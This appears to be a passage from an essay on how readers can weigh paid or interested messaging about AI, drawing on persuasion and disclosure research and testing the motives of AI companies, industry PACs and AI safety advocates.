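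Most of these corrections depend on numbers readers don't have, such as how many wordings a campaign tried and how good its test was. Readers with a few minutes can avoid much of this guesswork by changing what they evaluate.

A leaflet might say, "Your job is next. A phone company threw out 400 of its 1,000 support workers and gave their desks to a machine." The reader should start by restating the argument in neutral words, keeping every fact, number and step of reasoning and dropping the rest. The restated argument might be, "A phone company reduced its support staff from 1,000 to 600 in the year after it bought an AI system, so other jobs are at risk."

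The restatement is a new wording that no campaign selected. Suppose it feels like a 0.5 where the leaflet felt like a 2, and that plain restatements differ little in appeal, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Based on the restatement alone, the argument's expected merit is 0.5 ÷ 1.09, or 0.46, however many wordings the campaign tried. If the restatement had felt like a 1.5, the expected merit would have been 1.38, and the reader would have learned that the leaflet's force came mostly from its argument.

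A reader who dislikes the conclusion may write an unfairly weak restatement, which is also a way of selecting a wording. One safeguard is to ask whether the campaign would accept the restatement as accurate. It also helps to restate messages one agrees with, since people are least inclined to examine those.

Next, the reader checks the premises: whether the company had 1,000 support workers, whether 400 of them left, and whether the AI system had anything to do with it. The reader may be able to check the first two in the company's annual report, but probably not the third. For that, the reader has to rely on the source, so it matters who paid for the leaflet.

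The reader then looks for missing facts. The company may have moved the 400 workers to other departments, or lost 40 percent of its customers. Other phone companies may have bought the same system and kept all their staff. Reading the other side's material is often the quickest way to find such facts.

The reader should apply any remaining discount only after this. That discount should not cover the tested wording, which the restatement has already removed. It should mainly account for the campaign's choice of this company from all those it could have mentioned. The reader can handle that choice like the parent in the tutor example. With hundreds of companies to search, the campaign might find such a case 95 percent of the time if AI were reducing support jobs in general and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a reader who began at 50 percent should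 move to 54.

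## Do audiences already discount enough?

Advice to discount paid messages helps only people who don't already do so. Someone who automatically discounts an advertisement's claims by a third, then by another third because a critic of AI campaigns said to, will believe too little. Psychologists and economists have looked for this automatic discount by giving people one-sided information about questions whose answers the researchers know.

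### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short summaries of six legal cases. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor of a drugstore, so the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and the representative sued for false arrest. Everyone read the same neutral background. Depending on the case and the group, students then read the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's, both or neither. They guessed how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favor the plaintiff.

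The students knew they had seen less than the 20 jurors, because the instructions reminded them at each case. The arguments also contained no new facts or surprises, so a student could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

The side a student read was chosen at random, so it was no evidence of who had the better case. Averaged over the cases, the two groups should therefore have made the same predictions, but students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. Students who read both sides predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video for two of the cases, the gap between the groups that heard only one side was 4.9 votes.

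Students who read one side were also slightly more confident than those who read both. Each student gave a range meant to contain the true number of votes 90 percent of the time. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. One-sided evidence is consistent, and people seem to take consistency for reliability. In a later experiment, 60 percent of students expected the opposite, saying that hearing both sides would make them more confident.

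Before predicting, some students in that later experiment rated whether the side they hadn't read would have weaker or stronger arguments. This question cut the bias by more than half, from a gap of 7.1 votes between the groups to 2.7. On average they rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the bias came from barely considering that side, not from dismissing it.

### Averaging what is on the screen

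*Selection neglect* means treating a chosen sample of evidence as if it were the whole. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured it using a game with an exact solution. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the player earns money for estimating their average. The player sees one number and says whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows every remaining number on the side the player picked, and adds some from the other side only if it would otherwise show fewer than three. Players know these rules. Enke compares the computer to a news source that passes on what its audience already believes.

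In one round the first number was 150, so a sensible player would say "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two hidden ones must be below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70 in this game, so the best estimate is (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110. Players' estimates averaged 119. In a comparison group that was shown the two missing numbers as 70s, estimates averaged 110.

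As a group, players in this version of the game scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is a plain average of the visible numbers, but few of them made about half the necessary correction. About half of the players followed a recognizable rule, and 87 percent of those either corrected exactly or ignored the hidden numbers completely.

Arithmetic was not the main difficulty, since almost 80 percent of players could say what numbers above or below 100 would average. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown lowered the average score from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Feedback on six earlier rounds made no difference. Players neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. An advertisement packed with statistics may have a similar effect by keeping viewers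 too busy to wonder what it omits.

Selection neglect also affects people who handle selected evidence for a living. Mutual fund companies mostly advertise the funds that have done well. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median fund in the advertisements it examined ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. When tested, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised funds as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

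Ignoring selection leads to larger errors when the selection is more skillful. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, studied a game in which investors learn from how other people's investments turned out. Selection neglect was strong, and it did more harm when the other investors were sophisticated. Sophisticated investors turn down bad projects, so the results others see are better than the results of all projects would be. By the same logic, viewers who ignore selection will overestimate a professional campaign's case more than an amateur's.

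### Failing to hear bad news in silence

A skeptical audience should assume the worst about anything an interested party leaves out, as Milgrom's salesman example shows. Suppose AI companies know their own scores on a safety test, from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. They can publish the score or keep quiet, but they can't lie. A company with a 5 publishes. Silence then means a score from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so companies with a 3 or a 4 gain by publishing too. That leaves silence meaning a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so a company with a 2 also publishes. Only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers should treat every silent company as a 1.

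Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a simple game of this kind. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough about silence. The informed players' beliefs about how the others would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. If readers in the example took silence to mean a 2, a company with a 1 would gain by saying nothing.

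Receivers were too trusting only when they did not get repeated feedback. That seems to conflict with Enke's result, though the tasks differ and his players got feedback on only six rounds. The disagreement matters little for AI, because the public seldom gets feedback. People who read a company's safety report rarely find out later what it left out, and a forecast about AI in 2040 can't be checked for years.

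### What happens when people learn who is paying

Marketing researchers are more optimistic about audiences. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argue that people learn over their lives how advertisers and salespeople work, and use this knowledge when they notice someone trying to persuade them. For example, a shop assistant's compliment means something different to a customer who sees it as a sales technique. If they are right, naming the sponsor of an influencer's video should help viewers apply what they know about persuasion.

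Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. Students estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, gave them written advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, a note in large bold type under the advice revealed that the adviser was paid for high estimates.

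The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows what advisers told the estimators and how far this exceeded the advisers' private estimates. It is based on figures in Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| What advisers were paid for | Average advice | Excess over private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | under $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
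| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | over $7 |

Even honest advisers guessed too low, so their guess of $16.48 is a fairer baseline than the true value. Compared with that baseline, a hidden conflict of interest inflated the advice by $3.68 and a disclosed one by $7.68. Estimators who were told of the conflict therefore had to subtract $4 more than those who weren't, just to be no worse off. Cain and colleagues report that people generally discounted biased advice too little even after disclosure.

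They suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more to compensate for the discount they expected from the estimators, and others because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in further experiments.

People who receive advice have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The true figure was then 281 million, and the suggested answer was either 422 million or 141 million. Some students were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted it to be too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings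 had no detectable effect.

In other experiments, disclosure has reduced bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews studies in which this happened because advisers had reputations to protect, because clients could punish bad advice, or because the profession had a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to see. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and often gave figures outside it, so later feedback exposed them. They argue that real advisers are more often biased without meaning to be, and can plausibly deny it. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the distinction between detectable lies and deniable bias is useful for judging AI campaigns. A group that misreported the Hugging Face break-in would risk exposure, and disclosure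 of its funding might make it more careful. It would run much less risk by picking the three most alarming facts out of twenty, or by making a forecast that its donors like.

Cain and Banker also write that a patient may follow a doctor's advice even after the doctor discloses a financial interest, so as not to seem distrustful. This pressure weakens when people can ignore advice without the adviser noticing, so someone watching a video advertisement at home mostly escapes it.

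Political advertising is a closer comparison, and disclosure seems to work better there. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) showed people an attack ad from an unfamiliar group and varied how much they learned about the interests behind it. People who saw donor information were more supportive of the attacked candidate. *Attacks without consequence?* reports three experiments using attack ads that were identical except for the sponsor. Candidates did better when a party, and especially an outside group, made the attack for them. A vague name like American Mission may therefore help the super PAC that uses it.

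Dowling and Wichowsky suggest that voters discount an advertisement when they know more about its backers. But those voters may have discounted it too much or still too little. We can't tell which, because a campaign ad has no correct effect to compare with, whereas the jars of coins had a correct value. Some voters may have discounted the ad simply because they disliked the donors.

Labels that say how a message was produced appear to have less effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told that an AI wrote the argument, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing. The arguments changed people's views by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten readers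 believed them. Readers weren't necessarily wrong to give the labels no weight, because "written by AI" doesn't reveal who gains if they agree. But they probably should have given the label some weight when judging factual claims they couldn't check.

None of these experiments named an AI company or an AI safety donor as the sponsor. A researcher could cheaply test the effect of naming one by showing the same video to three groups, crediting it to Leading the Future for one, Public First for another, and nobody for the third.

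### When people discount too much

People can also discount too much. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman on the "weak evidence effect". One question about the spread of hybrid and electric cars mentioned a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. A small credit should make people slightly more likely to buy such cars, yet people given weak evidence like this can judge a prediction less likely than people given no evidence.

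That reaction can be sensible when the speaker is an advocate, as with the weak anecdote from a rich campaign. Otherwise it looks like the mistake Enke's players made. People may judge the prediction by the $250 they were told about and forget the other reasons for buying an electric car. The same habit would make people too trusting when a campaign shows its best evidence and too skeptical when someone shows them a minor point.

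General warnings can lower trust in true information as well as false. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

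Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) found something similar when they reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, games that teach players how misinformation works. Earlier analyses had suggested that the games helped people spot fake news. They distinguished players' ability to tell true items from false ones and their general tendency to answer "false". When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve that ability but made players more likely to call any item false.

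A general warning works especially badly when some people correct fully and others don't correct at all, as Enke found. If an advertisement cites three alarming studies out of ten because it has room for only three, a reader who takes it at face value ends up 77 percent confident that the chatbot is harmful, while one who allows for the selection ends up at 54 percent. Suppose the audience is split evenly between the two, and a warning about paid messages lowers everyone's confidence by 11.5 points. Average confidence is then correct, at 54 percent, but half the readers are at 65.5 percent and half at 42.5. Each is wrong by 11.5 points, which was also the average error before the warning.

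The prompts that worked in the experiments were more specific. Brenner and colleagues asked how strong the other side's arguments were likely to be, and Enke's hint mentioned the numbers players couldn't see. Both drew attention to missing evidence without suggesting that the visible evidence was false.

### Discounting only the other side

Warnings may also lead people to discount mainly the arguments they already disagree with. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper described two studies to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other suggested that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing.

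Some of this is reasonable, because unbiased readers who start with different beliefs can disagree about how good a source is. Suppose a source is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or no better than a coin toss, and it publishes a study saying that a chatbot harms teenagers. A reader who was 90 percent sure that the chatbot was harmless should now put the chance that the source is good at 26 percent. A reader who was 90 percent sure that it was harmful should put that chance at 62 percent.

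The doubter can reasonably distrust the study, but it should still make both readers think the chatbot is more likely to be harmful. A source of this mixed quality reports harm 70 percent of the time if the chatbot is harmful and 30 percent of the time if it isn't, so both readers should multiply their odds of harm by 7/3. That raises the doubter's probability from 10 percent to about 21 percent.

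Partisans probably don't reject everything from the other side, either. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters toward Harris, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that political advertisements have similarly small effects on different kinds of viewers. But these results don't show that people examine both sides' messages with equal care.

Readers who discount only one side's advertising can end up further from the right answer than readers who discount neither. Suppose the chatbot's maker answers the alarming advertisement with three reassuring studies, chosen in the same way. A reader who began 50 percent confident of harm should then stay at 50. A reader who takes both advertisements at face value will also stay there, because the two mistakes cancel. But a reader who allows for selection only in the company's advertisement will end up about 74 percent confident of harm, and one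 who allows for it only in the safety group's will end up at about 26 percent. If a general appeal for skepticism persuades each camp to examine only the other's advertising, people who had reached the right answer by accident will move away from it in opposite directions.

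## Should some sides be discounted more than others?

Because readers can go wrong by examining only one side's advertising, the same tests should apply to everyone. The results may still differ, because speakers differ in what they gain, what they disclose and how they came to their views. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- What does the speaker gain if the audience agrees?
- Can the audience see who is paying?
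- Is the reason the speaker gives in public the speaker's real reason?
- Did the speaker hold the belief before there was money in it?
- Does the statement hurt the speaker's own interests?

The answers matter only for the parts of an argument that readers can't check, such as a company's account of its own safety tests.

A statement against the speaker's interest can be strong evidence. Suppose a carmaker's engineer has a 30 percent chance of publicly calling its brakes dangerous if they are, and a 2 percent chance if they aren't. A driver who thinks the brakes are 50 percent likely to be dangerous should raise that to 94 percent if she calls them dangerous. If she calls them safe, the driver should lower it only to 42 percent, since she would probably say that either way.

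A company's warning about its own product deserves extra trust only if giving it hurts the company's interests. Calling a sports car "dangerously fast" in an advertisement can help sell it. Suppose the company would give that warning 60 percent of the time if the car was dangerous and 50 percent of the time if it wasn't. A driver who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the car was dangerous should then raise that to only about 55 percent. Much of the argument about AI companies is over whether their warnings hurt their interests or help sell their products.

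### The marketing theory

AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of extinction helps AI companies in two ways. It makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and it suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. Much of its evidence is about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary American rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. AlgorithmWatch doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives probably just saw how powerful the story was.

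The executives' failure to stop is weak evidence that they were insincere, because someone who thinks a race is dangerous may still refuse to be the only one to drop out. The timing is also ambiguous. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and a sudden advance in AI would prompt sincere people to speak up at the same time as it drew lawmakers' interest.

The belief is also much older than the AI Act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Nate Soares leads, has spent most of its history working on how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing an "extinction-grade catastrophe", according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, which had no product to market at the time. Marketing doesn't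 explain where the belief came from, though people can have new reasons for repeating it.

AlgorithmWatch notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, and calls the AI companies' opposite approach radically new. That contrast fits sincere belief at least as well as it fits a business motive. If frightening the public were good for business, some other dangerous industry would probably have done it already.

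The theory implies that people who hear about extinction should worry less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Extinction warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. But AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mainly about politicians, and nobody has run the experiment on them.

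### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which a company or industry bends regulation to serve itself. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he called the unexplained complexity inside AI systems "inherently very scary". Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. His theory is that frightened legislators will pass rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its smaller competitors can't. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

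A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". He added that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control.

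The exemption is good evidence against the charge as Sacks made it, because a company that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to propose exempting them. It doesn't rule out a milder version of the charge. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic already did so, so the law cost it little and could cost more for a large rival that had spent less on safety. The lost Chinese revenue was a real sacrifice, although Amodei gave no figure, but it is evidence of his views on China rather than his views on extinction.

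Sacks has a stake too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether both men's camps were hypocritical, since Sacks came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it said it feared.

The argument resumed in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centers and making business difficult for AI companies. Baker wants the industry to prosper, so his complaint is some evidence that the warnings hurt it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, evidently didn't think fear was good for sales either.

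Sacks and Baker could both be right, because the whole industry would share the cost of the warnings while Anthropic kept the benefit. Suppose the warnings cost AI companies $10 billion, including $2 billion for Anthropic, and lead to rules that win Anthropic $3 billion of business from its rivals. Anthropic would come out $1 billion ahead.

Amodei's answer to Baker also weakens his defense. He said that AI leaders' warnings were not the main cause of the public's negative view, which he called "a crisis of trust". If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic less than Baker thinks, which makes them weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $7 billion in October 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026. The warnings haven't ruined the company, but we don't know how fast it would have grown without them.

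### Which observations separate marketing from belief?

The table sets out what one would expect to see under each explanation.

| Observation | If the warnings are a sales or lobbying tactic | If the belief is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| The company warns of danger and keeps building | Expected | Expected, if it thinks others would build anyway |
| Its founders worried before they had a product | Surprising | Expected |
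| It supports rules that bind it and spare small rivals | Surprising, if startups are the target | Expected |
| Investors or its own strategists want fewer warnings | Surprising | Expected |
| It gives up revenue when a danger appears | Surprising, unless it has little choice | Expected |
| Private messages match public warnings | Surprising | Expected |

The first of these observations, that companies build AI while warning about it, helps least to tell the explanations apart, though critics cite it most often. Private messages would help best, but it took lawsuits to get such documents from the tobacco companies.

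Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. But a company that cared only about its reputation and legal bills might have done the same, since OpenAI was in the middle of a scandal and its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own safety rules.

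On balance, the evidence favors real belief among at least some founders, though they may also find the belief useful. But even sincere founders aren't typical judges. People start AI companies because they expect AI to be very powerful, so founders as a group probably overrate its power. People who think AI is far too dangerous to build tend not to start such companies, so founders may underrate how dangerous a given level of power would be. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey of safety experts that something would seem wrong if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

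A sentence can contain one claim that hurts the speaker's interests and another that helps them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". A company that builds AI may lose something by calling the passage turbulent, but it gains by calling it inevitable, because there is less reason to stop a company from doing what will happen anyway. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to say that superhuman AI is *not* inevitable, and a group that wants to halt AI needs people to believe that. So neither claim about inevitability deserves the extra trust given to statements against the speaker's interest.

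### Greg Brockman's two positions

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and five other technology executives signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on behalf of their companies. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and ensure their systems don't hack others. Yet *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, said some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

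The two positions can be compatible, since someone can want voluntary audits, or a single federal law, and still oppose fifty different state laws. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Rozen that the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

Such wording rules out almost nothing. Two of the candidates the group funds oppose "heavy-handed" regulation, which hardly anyone supports. Its affiliate Build American AI wrote that outside audits of the most advanced models will be important "if implemented properly and professionally", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. With that condition, Build American AI could support or oppose any audit law without changing its position.

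Positions on particular bills are more informative. Transformer reports that OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 too, but only after it had passed. Another group with backing from Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. So the industry has no single position, and Leading the Future has to satisfy donors who disagree with each other.

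Brockman's later behavior doesn't settle what he believes. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give it another $25 million in 2026. In May he said that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending. In June he told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had no plans to give the money, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He wrote that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming such a distraction for them, which is different from changing his mind about regulation. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes the reversal to pressure from staff, and someone might give in to that whatever they think of regulation.

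The promise about auditors deserves some weight, because outsiders can check whether the auditors were let in. Brockman's general support for regulation deserves very little, because he gives up nothing by expressing it.

Some of his employees have given better evidence of what they believe. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, Stan reports. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI workers' donations aligned with their competitor's side. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and strict rules could make those shares worth less. But these donors chose to come forward, so their gifts don't show what the rest of the staff think.

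### What safety advocates gain from alarm

An advocate's stake is usually much smaller than Brockman's in dollars, but it may be most of what the advocate has. Someone who works for a group that warns of extinction depends on that warning for a salary, a reputation and a circle of colleagues, and would lose much of this by concluding that the danger was small. Organizations have a stake too. MIRI (2024) ended a description of its communications strategy by advertising jobs, announcing its first fundraiser in five years and inviting donations.

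Advocates can also gain influence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, observed that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the safety movement's stated motives when those motives lead to "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking".

There is good evidence that MIRI's belief came before the money. It was founded around 2000, long before donors spent the half a billion dollars that Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted, starting in 2014. It has also cut back its technical research after concluding that such work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", which few research institutes would want to admit. The creators in the Frame Fellowship, most of them new to the subject, can't offer the same kind of evidence.

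Money can distort a debate without changing what any researcher believes. Suppose 100 researchers study AI and ten of them expect a catastrophe. If a donor pays those ten to speak full time, the public will hear mostly from them, even though all ten held that view before they were paid.

Reassuring statements go against a safety advocate's interest, so when a safety group says that a frightening incident was less serious than people think, readers should give that more weight than the group's next warning.

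### The advocates' dispute over candor

Safety advocates disagree about whether to lead with their real reasons. MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and believes governments will do this only if they understand that the technology would otherwise kill everyone. MIRI writes in its strategy, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." It adds that many people at other organizations privately agree but give a "watered-down version" in public. If so, those organizations are not leading with their real reasons, but MIRI doesn't name them.

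Soares made the fuller argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped draft it concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weakened a little more.

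Soares concluded the opposite. He noted that politicians such as J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a way to entrench big companies, and he thought their suspicion made sense. People who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports, he reasoned, so the request looked "fishy". On this view, advocates who hide their reason invite listeners to guess a worse one, such as regulatory capture. Soares concedes that the episode fits his friend's view as well as his own.

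Soares cites praise for his book with Yudkowsky as evidence that bluntness works, and he is unusually open about how he gathered it. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction didn't answer, and most elected officials declined to comment. The five endorsements are useful evidence because Soares also reports how many professionals they approached. But praising a book is much easier than supporting a worldwide shutdown, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. Soares also had a book to sell, and the essay asks readers to pre-order it.

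John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but would start with worries about children and data centers. He told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First likewise expects that jobs, surveillance and children will draw crowds and that extinction won't. The Seismic Foundation's strategy is similar. The commentator Anton Leicht objects to building a popular movement at all. He fears that it would eventually drop the issue of extinction, and that popular demands such as a ban on new data centers would make poor policy and make the experts lose credibility.

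Leading with jobs isn't dishonest in itself. A good way to find someone's real reason for a proposal is to ask what would make them drop it. Suppose a campaigner who talks only about jobs wants the government to license AI systems, and a careful study then finds that AI isn't reducing employment. If he would still want licenses because he fears extinction, his support for them was never evidence about jobs. Similarly, if the donors to a super PAC that talks about beating China would oppose state AI laws even if China had no AI industry, then China isn't their reason for opposing those laws.

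A campaigner can pass this test by adding one sentence, such as "I worry most about extinction, but this law would help with both." PauseAI comes close, since it forbids "tactical self-censorship" and has its volunteers acknowledge existing harms while warning that more powerful AI will make them worse. Sherman was frank with a reporter, but a parent who hears him talk about children may never read the interview.

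### Does refusing to test earn more trust?

Speaking bluntly is also a way to persuade people. MIRI writes that it speaks bluntly because "we think it has the best chance of real success". It believes that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Soares advises people to speak as if the danger were obvious, because listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed. PauseAI tells volunteers to show their emotions and make individuals feel responsible.

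MIRI does some testing too. It asks supporters to share its material and "tell us how it performs". Soares asked his friend from the SB 1047 campaign which endorsements would most impress people in Washington. Such informal tests are much weaker than choosing the best of 18 wordings in a large trial, so they justify only a small discount. But MIRI's staff have argued about AI for more than two decades and have presumably kept the phrases that worked.

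MIRI's approach does give listeners reason to trust that it believes what it says. Its opening topic wasn't picked from a survey, so it shows what MIRI considers the main danger. But listeners shouldn't count its writers as independent judges, since MIRI looks for people who share its perspective.

A blunt tone alone proves little, because anyone can adopt one. It is harder to fake a record of saying the same thing to every audience for years, even when that means losing invitations. Readers can check this record by comparing a group's old statements with its new ones.

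### Comparison by test

| Test | Safety advocates | Industry opponents of regulation | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they gain? | Jobs, grants, status and donations | Higher returns on AI investments | Sales, investment and favorable rules |
| Is the sponsor visible? | Often, but Public First Action had about $60 million from donors it need not name | Yes for Leading the Future's main donors; not for most of Build American AI's | Yes for company statements; less clear when executives fund outside groups |
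| Is the public reason the real one? | Yes for MIRI; doubtful for groups that fear extinction and talk only about jobs | Doubtful when the message is about China or Trump | Unclear without private documents |
| Did the belief come first? | Yes for MIRI; not for many newly funded creators | Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed state AI laws, but it also invests in AI | Apparently for some founders |
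| What would count against their interest? | Saying that a danger is smaller than people think | Backing a strict, binding law before it passes | Warning of danger, if it really costs them business |

Each row matters for different claims, so the rows don't add up to a total score. Someone reading a company's report on its own unpublished safety tests should care most about what the company gains. Someone wondering whether a group's support for a jobs law is evidence about jobs should care most about the group's real reason for supporting it.
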